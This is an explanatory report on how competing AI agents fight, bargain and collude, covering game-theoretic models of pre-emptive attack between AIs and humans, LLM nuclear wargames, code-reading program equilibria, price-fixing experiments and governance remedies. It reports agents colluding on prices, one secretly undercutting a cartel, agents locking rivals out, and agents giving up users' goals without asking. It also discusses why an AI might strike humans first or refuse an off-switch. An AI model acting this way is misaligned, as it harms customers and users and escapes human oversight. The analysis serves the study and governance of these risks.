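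An agent may also strike first when both sides agree on the odds but can't trust each other's promises. Suppose A and B share 100 units of computing time in each of two years. A fight now would destroy a fifth of the total and give the winner the rest for both years. A would win 90% of the time, so it expects 144 units from fighting. By next year, B will have grown so much that it would win 90% of the time. B will then expect 72 units from a fight and won't accept less, which leaves at most 28 for A. Even if B gives A all 100 units in the first year, A gets only 128, so it attacks now.

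Both agents would prefer a deal that gave A 150 units over the two years. B would keep 50 units, instead of the 16 it expects from fighting now. But A can't rely on B to hand over 50 units in the second year, when B could take more by force.

A smaller shift might not lead to war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 70%, A could count on at least 56 units in the second year, so a large enough share of the first year's 100 units would persuade it not to attack. Goldstein similarly argues that sudden jumps in AI capability would be more dangerous than steady growth, because steady growth gives the sides time to adjust their terms.

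Some deals themselves shift power from one side to the other. In Goldstein's example, people might ask an AI system to accept an off-switch in return for something it wants. Once it did, it would have little power to make them keep their side of the deal.

### When striking first improves the odds

Now suppose the odds depend on who starts the fight. A wins with probability p if it strikes first and with probability q if B does, so the first-strike advantage is p − q. By fighting, A loses value equal to a share a of the prize, and B loses a share b.

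If A strikes first, it expects p − a. If B strikes first, it expects 1 − q − b. Suppose a peaceful division gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers peace only if x is at least p − a. B prefers it only if 1 − x is at least 1 − q − b, which means that x is at most q + b. A suitable x exists only if p − a is no greater than q + b, or:

p − q ≤ a + b

A peaceful division is possible only if the first-strike advantage is no larger than what the two sides together lose by fighting. If p is 0.7, q is 0.3 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, each expects 0.6 from striking first, and no division can give 0.6 to both. If each side loses 0.25 by fighting, each expects only 0.45, so A can have any share from 0.45 to 0.55. The sides can fail to agree even if both know the odds exactly and neither is growing stronger. To agree, they would need a reliable way to promise not to strike.

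An agent may strike first because it suspects its rival will, even when there is a deal both prefer to fighting. Suppose fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.25 and the deal is an equal division. An agent then gets 0.5 from peace and expects 0.45 from striking first. If its rival strikes first, it expects 0.05. If both strike at once with even odds, each expects 0.25. An agent therefore does better to strike if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to do so.

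### What changes with many agents

Ten agents form 45 pairs that could fight, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If one pair in a thousand had no peaceful way to divide what they were competing for, a group of ten would probably contain no such pair, but a group of 1,000 would contain about 500. A large population is also likely to include an agent growing fast enough to alarm the others near it.

But a fight also affects how each side compares with everyone else. Suppose A, B and C each have 100 units of computing power. A destroys B in a surprise attack, losing 40 units and capturing 20. A now has 80 units, which puts it behind C. If A had captured 60 units, it would have 120 and lead. Conquest may benefit AI agents more than countries, because a winner can immediately run copies of itself on captured computers.

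The same problem discourages attacks on a growing rival. All its neighbours would benefit if an agent stopped it, but the attacker would suffer the losses from fighting, so each would prefer another to do it.

Other agents can also unite against an attacker, but they may have to act quickly. In the earlier example, an agent with 30 units of power faces four rivals with 20 each. If it can take over a victim's computers without losses, it has 50 units after its first conquest, while the three remaining rivals have 60 between them and can still stop it. After its second conquest it has 70, and the last two rivals have only 40 between them.

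Goldstein recalls Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty. The mob could overpower him, but only if its members coordinate. Agents can exchange messages much faster than a mob can, which should help them act together. But they also have to know who attacked. An agent that could disguise its attack as another's might get two rivals to fight each other while it stayed out.

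### The case for attacking early

The costs a and b are shares of the prize, so they shrink as the prize grows. If two advanced AIs were competing to control most of the world's resources for centuries, even a devastating fight might cost each only 1% of what was at stake. A first-strike advantage of more than 2 percentage points would then rule out a peaceful division. The winner might also prevent new rivals from arising, so it would not have to worry about its reputation or revenge.

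Advanced AI could also cause large, sudden shifts in power. Goldstein gives three reasons: developers keep using more computing power and data, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. People would then be the declining side, with a motive to attack while they could still win. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. An AI that foresaw such an attack would have a motive to strike first. An AI could also be the declining side if it expected a newer model to overtake it within months.

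Goldstein considers AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's, that can reason strategically, and that are about as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. In that case, he thinks war is relatively likely, because the two sides would have no earlier wars from which to judge the odds, and test scores are a poor guide to who would win a fight. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

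Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, fighting a limited war is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Countries can coordinate on obvious limits, such as sparing each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to spare in return.

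Some of these problems would be smaller between two AIs. Copies of one model would probably estimate the odds similarly, and the two sides could agree to spare each other's data centres and backups. But sudden shifts in power would be just as dangerous.

### The case for waiting

A side that is growing stronger usually does better to wait. In the two-year example, B would expect 16 units from attacking now, but would be sure of at least 72 in the second year if it avoided a fight until then. It would attack early only if it feared that A was about to. This weakens the argument that a rapidly improving AI would attack people as soon as it could, although people would still have a reason to attack it.

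Uncertainty also makes fighting less attractive to an agent with diminishing returns. Suppose two agents can split 100 units equally, or one can strike first, with a 70% chance of winning the 80 units that survive the fight and a 30% chance of getting nothing. An agent that values every unit equally prefers to strike, because it expects 56 units instead of a certain 50. An agent whose benefit is the square root of its units prefers the equal split, because its benefit is about 7.1 from 50 units and an expected 6.3 from striking. Agents with a single, unlimited goal are the most likely to take the gamble.

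An attacker may also misjudge the odds, because it can't rehearse a surprise attack on the real target without giving itself away. A failed attack could lead surviving copies of the target, other agents and people to retaliate together. An agent running on computers that people maintain would be especially vulnerable, since those people could cut off its power.

Trade gives each side more to lose from fighting, because a destroyed partner can't trade. With a first-strike advantage of 0.4 and losses from fighting of 0.1 each, no deal was possible. If each side would also lose trade worth 0.1 of the prize, their combined losses would rise to 0.4, just enough to make an equal division possible. Goldstein recommends more trade between people and AI systems for a similar reason. Trade helps less if one side expects to replace everything the other supplies.

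Current agents have little chance of defeating humanity, so an early attack on people would not be worth the risk for them. Attacks between agents are easier to imagine. An agent that can shut down a rival's program with one command has a large first-strike advantage and loses almost nothing by using it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital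 and cities.

The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened cities or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats and attacks usually didn't make rivals back down, and opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return its forces to where they had started.

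Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Each Claude copy rated the other's threats as highly credible, but the threats deterred neither copy.

GPT-5.2 lost all of Payne's open-ended games against other models but won 75% of those with a deadline, where it was much more aggressive. As a deadline approaches, there is less time left in which restraint could bring any benefit. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of which threatened the country's survival, so Payne can't isolate the effect of the deadline.

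Only one of the three moves to all-out war was deliberate. Gemini made it in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. Every nuclear-level move carried a 5% to 15% risk of such an accident. If the risk were 10% a turn, a side that spent ten turns at that level would have a 65% chance of at least one accident.

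Schelling described how a side can use this kind of risk as a threat. A passenger can't believably threaten to drown everyone in a boat, but he can believably threaten them by rocking it, because it may tip over even if no one wants it to. Two agents that threatened each other this way could end up in a war that neither chose.

### Why role-play is weak evidence

Payne's rules made peace difficult. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, and the side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained. A game could end in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or a decision on points, but not in a settlement. In the scenario where Gemini launched its attack, both players read in their instructions that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation would mean annihilation. Gemini's choice may therefore show only that it accepted these claims.

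The models were also playing characters. Payne based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic. He argues that the characters did not determine the results, because the models behaved differently under the same instructions. This is reasonable evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show what any of them would do with real weapons. Their choices had no real consequences, and a model may have been writing what a leader in a Cold War thriller would do. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

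Other simulations have similar limits. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a wargame in which all five models tested became more aggressive in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback. Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves in various scenarios for *AI as Strategist*, a book chapter listed by the research institute RAND. He found that even models aware of the danger could get drawn into an escalating exchange, but he calls this evidence anecdotal because he ran only a few trials.

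Most of this work involves two sides, so it can't show whether bystanders or coalitions would restrain an attacker. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) involved more parties. In this Arctic defence wargame, people played NATO members and an AI system played Russia. NSI concluded that the AI could keep up effective pressure on human decision-makers. But the AI ran only one country, and its instructions gave it Russian priorities and limits on escalation.

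Role-play is more informative about an AI that advises a government, because officials might give it instructions much like Payne's. Giving agents real tasks and tools is a better way to learn how they treat rivals in ordinary work. Anthropic did this in an experiment with three copies of a model on one server, where locking the others out first took little effort and was effective. Under the bargaining model, an agent that cares only about winning will keep such an advantage, but some of the Mythos agents gave it up to negotiate.

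## Can agents settle contests among themselves?

If ten equal agents in a Tullock contest for $1,000 spent nothing and drew lots, each agent's expected profit would rise from $10 to $100. For n equal agents and a prize worth V, it would rise by a factor of n, from V/n² to V/n.

Each agent also has an incentive to break the settlement. If nine agents spend nothing, the tenth can buy one raffle ticket for $1 and make a $999 profit. Suppose the agents meet over a new prize every week and go back to competing for good once anyone cheats. Compared with keeping the deal, the cheat gains $899 in the first week and then loses $90 a week, so cheating is profitable unless the deal would have lasted about ten more weeks. With two agents, the cheat gains $499 and then loses $250 a week, so two more weeks are enough to deter it. Larger groups therefore gain more in total from a settlement but find it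 harder to keep. If the contest happens only once, no later loss deters cheating, so the agents need another way to make their promises reliable.

### Merging

Companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argues that AIs face the same choice and that merging would suit them much better. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each hides information from the other. A merged company avoids some of these problems, but its managers and staff may still put their own interests first.

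Two AIs could instead build a third, whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, and hand over all their information and property to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, while they were building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. The two AIs could also hand over their property in small steps, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

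Agents that merge need to choose their joint goal carefully. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips merges with one that wants pencils, the joint AI values each item equally, and a unit of matter makes 10 paperclips or 11 pencils. The joint AI would make only pencils, because making any paperclips would lower its total. The paperclip agent would do better to insist on a rule that reserved half the matter for paperclips.

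Dai suggests that any society of AIs might eventually merge into one. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, considers what this would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect people's property. But AIs that merged would have no conflicts for such laws to settle. An AI that lets people shut it down might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

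Current agents can't merge this way, because the proposal requires goals that can be written down and averaged. A language model's goals, if it has any, are spread across billions of numbers called weights, and nobody knows how to extract them. If AIs become better at cooperating only gradually, they may need laws for a long time. Conflicts between copies of one model are easier to resolve when they come only from different instructions, because the users could agree on a joint instruction.

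### Agents that read each other's code

Agents that remain separate may be able to trust each other if each can read the other's program. Suppose two equal agents compete for $1,000, and each can spend either $250 or nothing. If neither spends anything, they draw lots.

| Expected profits (A, B) | B holds back | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | $500, $500 | $0, $750 |
| A competes | $750, $0 | $250, $250 |

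The two agents face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets $250 more by competing, whatever the other does. Both therefore compete and get $250 each, although they would have got $500 each if neither had competed.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, CliqueBot. In the $1,000 contest, CliqueBot would hold back if the other program's code was identical to its own, and compete otherwise.

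Suppose both owners submit CliqueBot. Each program compares the two codes, finds that they match and holds back, so each owner expects $500. If B's owner instead submits a program that always competes, hoping to get $750, A's program finds that the codes differ and competes too, so B's owner gets only $250. If B's owner submits a different program that holds back, A's program still competes and B's owner gets nothing. Neither owner can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

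*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program like CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself if someone adds even a comment to the copy's code. Agents from different developers would never have matching code, so they would not cooperate under this rule.

Critch, Dennis and Russell study a more flexible program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No rival can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, because a sound proof system never proves a false statement.

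When two DupocBots meet, each holds back only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Roughly, if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then by this theorem one can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs hold back". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and hold back, which makes the statement true. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists. If both programs search far enough, they find it, and each owner expects $500. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this result with Lean, software that checks proofs.

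A program can also simulate its rival to see what it does. Two programs that simulated each other could go on forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that sometimes cooperates without simulating its rival. Suppose a program cooperates 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its rival and copies the result. If two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the others do too. With three players, however, each run starts an average of 1.9 new ones, and the number of simulations can grow without limit, so this simple method doesn't extend to large groups.

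Language models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs for games like these in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025).

### When agents can't check each other

An agent could show its rival CliqueBot and then run something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always change what its program does without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither had seen the other's code. In the $1,000 contest, both agents would then compete.

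Testing a rival's behaviour solves only part of the problem, because an agent can behave well in tests and differently when it can tell it isn't being tested. Even a copy of a language model's weights would not be enough, because nobody can yet prove how a large model will behave in every situation, and the weights don't include the private instructions from its user. Partial information may still help. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with simple programs, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other.

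Agents may also misrepresent how strong they are. Suppose one agent can buy effort at a quarter of the other's cost. This stronger agent expects $640 from competing and its rival expects $40, so the stronger agent would refuse a lottery with equal odds. Both would gain from a lottery that gave the stronger agent an 80% chance. But an agent with ordinary costs could pretend to be the stronger one to get those odds, and a rival that suspected this might prefer to compete.

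### Races to commit

Even agents that can trust each other's promises must agree on who gets what. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* cites a proof that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each side gets more than it could guarantee itself. For example, if the two agents can use uneven lotteries, they could settle on $500 each, or on $740 for one and $260 for the other.

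An agent can exploit this by committing first. Suppose A changes its code so that it can never accept less than $740, and B learns of this. B expects only $250 from competing, so it does best to take the remaining $260. B has the same reason to commit before A does. If both commit to $740 before they hear from each other, no deal is possible and each gets $250.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once. Good intentions may not prevent a disaster. In one of his examples, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who makes unfair demands but use different formulas for fairness. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them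 into war.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose their commitments more carefully. Kokotajlo replies that careful thought takes time, and an agent that waits may have to accept a rival's terms. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do it by changing its code. He is still not certain that the problem is serious.

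Agents could agree that commitments take effect only after a delay, and that each agent can withdraw its own before then. This gives them a chance to notice a clash, though they might then race to be the last to withdraw. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a more general solution. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

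### Copies and newcomers

A lottery with an equal chance for every agent rewards owners who run more agents. If two owners run one agent each in a lottery for $1,000, both expect $500. If one of them adds eight copies, that owner has nine of the ten agents in the draw and expects $900 before paying for the copies.

The other owner can make copies too, and the settlement then becomes another Tullock contest, with copies as the tickets. If a copy costs $1, each owner does best to run 250. Together they spend $500, the same as they would have spent without a settlement. If copies were cheaper, the owners would only make more of them. They could avoid this by giving each owner a fixed share, but they would need to know who owned which agents.

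Newcomers cause a similar problem even if nobody makes copies. Suppose it costs $10 to set up an agent and anyone may join the lottery. New agents keep joining until there are 100, each with an expected $10 from the draw, and setup costs use up the whole $1,000 prize. The ordinary contest attracted only ten agents at this setup cost. If the members refuse to admit anyone new, an outsider can buy a ticket for $1 and win, because the members have all promised to spend nothing. They must then either pay the outsider to stay away or start competing again.

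### Settlements at customers' expense

Sellers who agree to charge more gain at their customers' expense. Suppose several sellers buy a product for $10 a unit and together sell 100 units at $11. They then agree to charge $14 and sell only 80. Their combined profit rises from $100 to $320. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, customers lose $270, partly because some stop buying. The agreement is positive-sum for the sellers but leaves sellers and customers together $50 worse off.

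The agents in Anthropic's pricing game colluded in this way with and without a private channel. With the channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. Without it, the agents only matched each other's prices on a public board. Matching prices is weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers of identical products may also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. Anthropic didn't report how far prices rose.

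*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that agents that could send messages fixed prices without being told to collude. In one simulation they agreed at once, and in another a single agent tested higher prices and the others followed. Fish and colleagues had already found that language models would keep prices high without being told to, according to the summary of their work in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

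*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such high prices collapse. Most of the sellers ran DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. Patient sellers had instructions to pursue long-term profit, while short-sighted ones pursued only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
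| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one running a smaller model | 21% |

Collusion was weak among five sellers, as one would expect if cheating is more tempting in a larger group. Anthropic reported collusion in groups of three to eight but didn't publish results by group size, so its larger groups may have colluded less. Its agents also ran different models, and some had a private channel.

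In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, differences between sellers usually weakened collusion, but a difference in model size had almost no effect because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found that groups of sellers running different models were not always less likely to collude. A market with many AI developers may therefore still have high prices.

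How a company sets up its agents can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers. When agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round, they could keep prices high. When they saw only summaries of past results and updated their pricing plans occasionally, prices fell towards the competitive level.

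### Would anyone punish a cheat?

Sellers may charge high prices because they are enforcing an agreement or because they have misjudged the market. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a simulated market partway through and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price. If both sellers had been charging $1.81, for example, one would drop to $1.63. They then compared the rival's next price with its price in the original market. Even a seller that cared only about its current profit would lower its own price by 29% to 44% of the cut, so they counted only a larger response as punishment.

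Only one of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game without extra training punished cheating. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model without the extra training, set its prices so far above the most profitable level that it earned about an eighth of what it would have earned by competing normally.

Tran and Yu then trained copies of this model against different rivals. Copies trained against a rival that matched their last price learned to keep prices high, but never learned to punish. Copies trained against a rival that cheated learned to match its price cuts, though only four of nine training runs produced agents that could enforce high prices. When agents played against their own copies, both types could earn the same profits, and an inspector who looked only at prices and profits couldn't have told them apart.

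The cause of high prices affects the remedy, even though it matters little to customers and Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on the prices themselves. A seller that has misjudged the market might lower its prices if given better information, whereas a cartel member might use the same information to catch members who undercut the cartel. The cause also matters legally. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) says that illegal collusion requires an agreement, and that sellers who keep prices high without communicating are generally acting lawfully. The private deals in Anthropic's game would therefore be easier to prosecute than the matching on the public board.

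Cheating can break up a cartel that nobody enforces. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the AI testing company Andon Labs had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in a simulation, where they could email each other under false names. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), all three paid $1.50 per drink, and Sol proposed that none of them charge less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol dishonestly charged $2.14, giving up one cent of profit per drink for a chance to take its rivals' customers. This also made drinks slightly cheaper for buyers.

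### Giving up a user's goal

An agent can also settle a contest by sacrificing its own user's interests. In Anthropic's server experiment, some agents accepted the result of a tournament and gave up their users' goals without asking them. A lawyer would need the client's consent to settle a lawsuit this way.

The user might well have agreed, since an owner who cares only about profit should welcome a lottery that raises the expected profit from $250 to $500. But suppose two agents want the last seat on a flight, one for a user going to a funeral and the other for a user planning a weekend away. Half the time, a lottery would give the seat to the person who needs it less. The mourner would probably rather pay the other traveller to give up the seat, but an agent told only to book the flight may not know enough to offer this.

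The agents could agree to stop fighting at once, then ask their users before giving anything up. A pause is easy to reverse, while a surrendered codebase or a missed funeral may not be. Asking takes time, however, and some contests end within seconds. Users could set limits in advance, such as the lowest share their agent may accept. These limits would also protect users from rivals that start fights expecting the agent to give in. But if both users set their limits too high, their agents won't be able to reach a deal.

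## What can people do to limit harmful competition?

When agents can't settle a contest, or settle it in a way that harms someone else, people can change the contest. They can alter the resources that effort takes, the prize, what agents know about each other, or the penalty for doing harm.

### A fee on effort

Suppose ten sales agents compete for an order worth $1,000 by sending messages to the customer, and each message costs 10 cents in computing time. If the contest works like a raffle, the Tullock formula predicts that they will spend a total of $900 and send 9,000 messages. If the messaging service adds a fee of 30 cents per message, the agents still spend $900, but they send only 2,250 messages at 40 cents each. Computing accounts for $225 of the total, and the service collects the other $675.

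The agents are no better off, since each still expects a profit of $10. But the customer gets a quarter as many messages, and the $675 can be spent on something useful.

The service would do better to give this money to people outside the contest than to refund it to the agents, because refunds would attract newcomers. If the service split each agent's fees among the other nine, each agent's expected profit would rise to $77.50. If an agent costs $10 to set up, 75 agents would then enter instead of ten, and they would together spend $997 on setup and computing, compared with $325 for ten agents without refunds.

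A fee discourages useful effort as much as wasted effort. If the agents were designing a footbridge, a fee that quadrupled the price of design work would leave the town with a quarter as much of it. Ideally, the fee equals the harm that the effort does to outsiders. Economists call such a fee a Pigouvian tax.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of charging agents to add entries to a shared database. An agent would pay a high fee for an entry that was 95% redundant and a low fee for something new, because repetitive entries make searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone. Setting the fee requires a way to measure how useful an entry is, and the paper acknowledges that repetition can be desirable. It also suggests a tiny tax on every exchange between agents, to discourage them from haggling by making huge numbers of offers.

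### Caps, lotteries and shared prizes

The table compares the fee with other measures for ten equal agents and a $1,000 prize.

| Measure | Resources used on effort | Fees collected | Expected profit of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $0 | $10 |
| Fee of three times the cost of effort | $225 | $675 | $10 |
| Half the prize shared equally | $450 | $0 | $55 |
| Spending cap of $20 per agent | $200 | $0 | $80 |
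| Lottery with equal odds | $0 | $0 | $100 |

The lottery comes out best because effort has no value in the table. When effort is useful, as in the footbridge contest, one compromise is to draw lots among entries that pass a test. A research agency with money for ten projects could choose at random from the best 30 proposals. Teams would still have to write good proposals, but they would gain nothing by polishing one that was already safely in the top 30.

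A cap on how many tickets each agent may buy removes the advantage of being efficient. Without a cap, an agent that can buy tickets at a quarter of its rival's price wins 80% of the time. If a cap holds both to 100 tickets, each wins half the time. This may be fairer if the first agent merely has a richer owner, but it is a loss if that agent is better at the job.

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do per second or per day. It suits contests where agents compete only on speed, like those that flooded Anthropic's job queue. A ticket site could go further by collecting orders for an hour and then drawing lots, which would make a faster connection useless. But a rate limit can stop urgent work, such as a defender's attempt to check thousands of records during a break-in.

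Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that websites give agents a separate entrance, which a site could slow or close during a flood of requests without shutting people out. To attract agents, the site could set looser limits there than on its ordinary pages. When Chan and colleagues wrote, agents also had reason to use a separate entrance because they still struggled with pages designed for people, but that reason disappears as agents improve.

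Funders can also adjust the size of a prize to get the right amount of useful effort. In the earlier example of a discovery worth $10 million, a $10 million prize attracted too many teams and a $4 million prize too few. A prize of $5.5 million would attract four teams, the best number. But the funder would need to know the teams' costs and chances of success to work this out.

### Who is behind an agent?

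A fee per message still works if an owner makes copies of an agent, because the owner pays for the messages each copy sends. Caps, lotteries and equal shares are easier to evade by making copies. If each agent may spend $20, an owner can spend $200 by running ten. These measures therefore work only if someone can tell which agents have the same owner.

Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to the people or companies responsible for them, much as number plates and registries link cars to drivers. Each agent would also carry its own identifier, so that investigators could trace the helpers it created. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it only for purposes such as legal action. A leak could still expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers.

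For benefits meant for individuals, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest requiring proof that each claimant is a different human. Some systems scan people's irises, and others ask people to vouch for those they know. These checks would stop one person from claiming a thousand shares, as long as people didn't sell their credentials.

The same paper proposes giving every user an equal budget of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. Each agent could bid most for what its user needed most. But a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would be left out.

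People may be able to trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which someone places distinctive text, called a canary, where a suspicious agent will read it. The company that runs the agent's model can then search its records for the text and find the customer whose agent read it. In tests on real agents, simple canaries were almost always detectable when nobody tried to hide them. Canaries based on meaning rather than exact wording also remained detectable despite attempts to remove them. The method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on a private machine, because no company has records to search.

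A rival can know who owns an agent without knowing how the agent will behave. Outside auditors could certify, for example, that an agent deletes confidential information after a negotiation. But a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't.

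### Reputation, bonds and judges

An online marketplace could give a seller's agent a signed record of its completed sales, which a buyer's agent could check before buying. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes such records as digital versions of licences and certificates. Buyers would have to trust the marketplace, and sellers would need lasting identities. If a new identity costs $1, an agent can cheat once for a large profit, then start again without the bad reputation.

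A bond can deter cheating even if the agents never meet again. Suppose ten agents agree to draw lots for $1,000, and one of them can gain $899 by breaking the agreement. Each first places a bond in escrow with a third party. If the third party catches half of all cheats and keeps their bonds, a bond of $1,800 makes cheating slightly unprofitable. But small owners may not be able to lock up $1,800 for an expected profit of $100. If the third party also wrongly punishes 1% of honest agents, the bond costs each of them $18 on average.

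Software can release a bond automatically when a payment arrives, but it can't easily assess the quality of a report. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that an independent AI judge make such decisions, and warns that agents might try to manipulate it. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes automatic monitors that flag suspicious behaviour, a second system that can freeze an account while it gathers evidence, and human review for only the hardest cases. Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends keeping some triggers secret.

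Experiments give mixed support for judges. The fair judge in *The Hunger Game Debate* made agents less competitive but halved their accuracy on searches. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, agents that objected to cheating had no judge to appeal to. According to Clark, the DeepMind researchers concluded that such groups need penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence, and ways to resolve disputes.

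### Who pays for the damage?

The law can make owners pay for the harm their agents do. In the bank theft described earlier, the owner gained $9,000 and the company lost $25,000. If the penalty is repaying the full loss, the theft is unprofitable on average only when the chance of having to repay is above 36%. An owner with no money to lose may still find the theft worthwhile. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them.

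Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling a human representative will work well for AI agents. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail when agents' decisions are hard to interpret and the agents act very quickly and in large numbers.

Some agents may also have no identifiable owner. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on the history of non-human legal persons, such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers. In each case, the law worked through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced. Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient, because what matters is whether the law can be enforced.

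*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about new legal entities. In its hypothetical example, an agent makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and the copies then use other companies' models. A court would struggle to decide which agent was responsible for any damage. The paper argues that legal entities for AIs, which it calls A-corps, would come under pressure to organise themselves into lasting bodies with coherent goals, which would respond to liability. Liability would work only if an A-corp had something a court could take away.

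Reversing an agent's actions can sometimes repair the damage, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. But Chan and colleagues warn that developers and users may become less careful if they expect others to undo their agents' mistakes. Agents may also fight more often if fights do less lasting damage, as in the hawk-dove game.

### What is already in use?

Companies already use some of the necessary technical standards. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. Google followed with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different developers communicate, and worked with large companies on its adoption. These standards help agents negotiate but don't enforce the agreements they reach.

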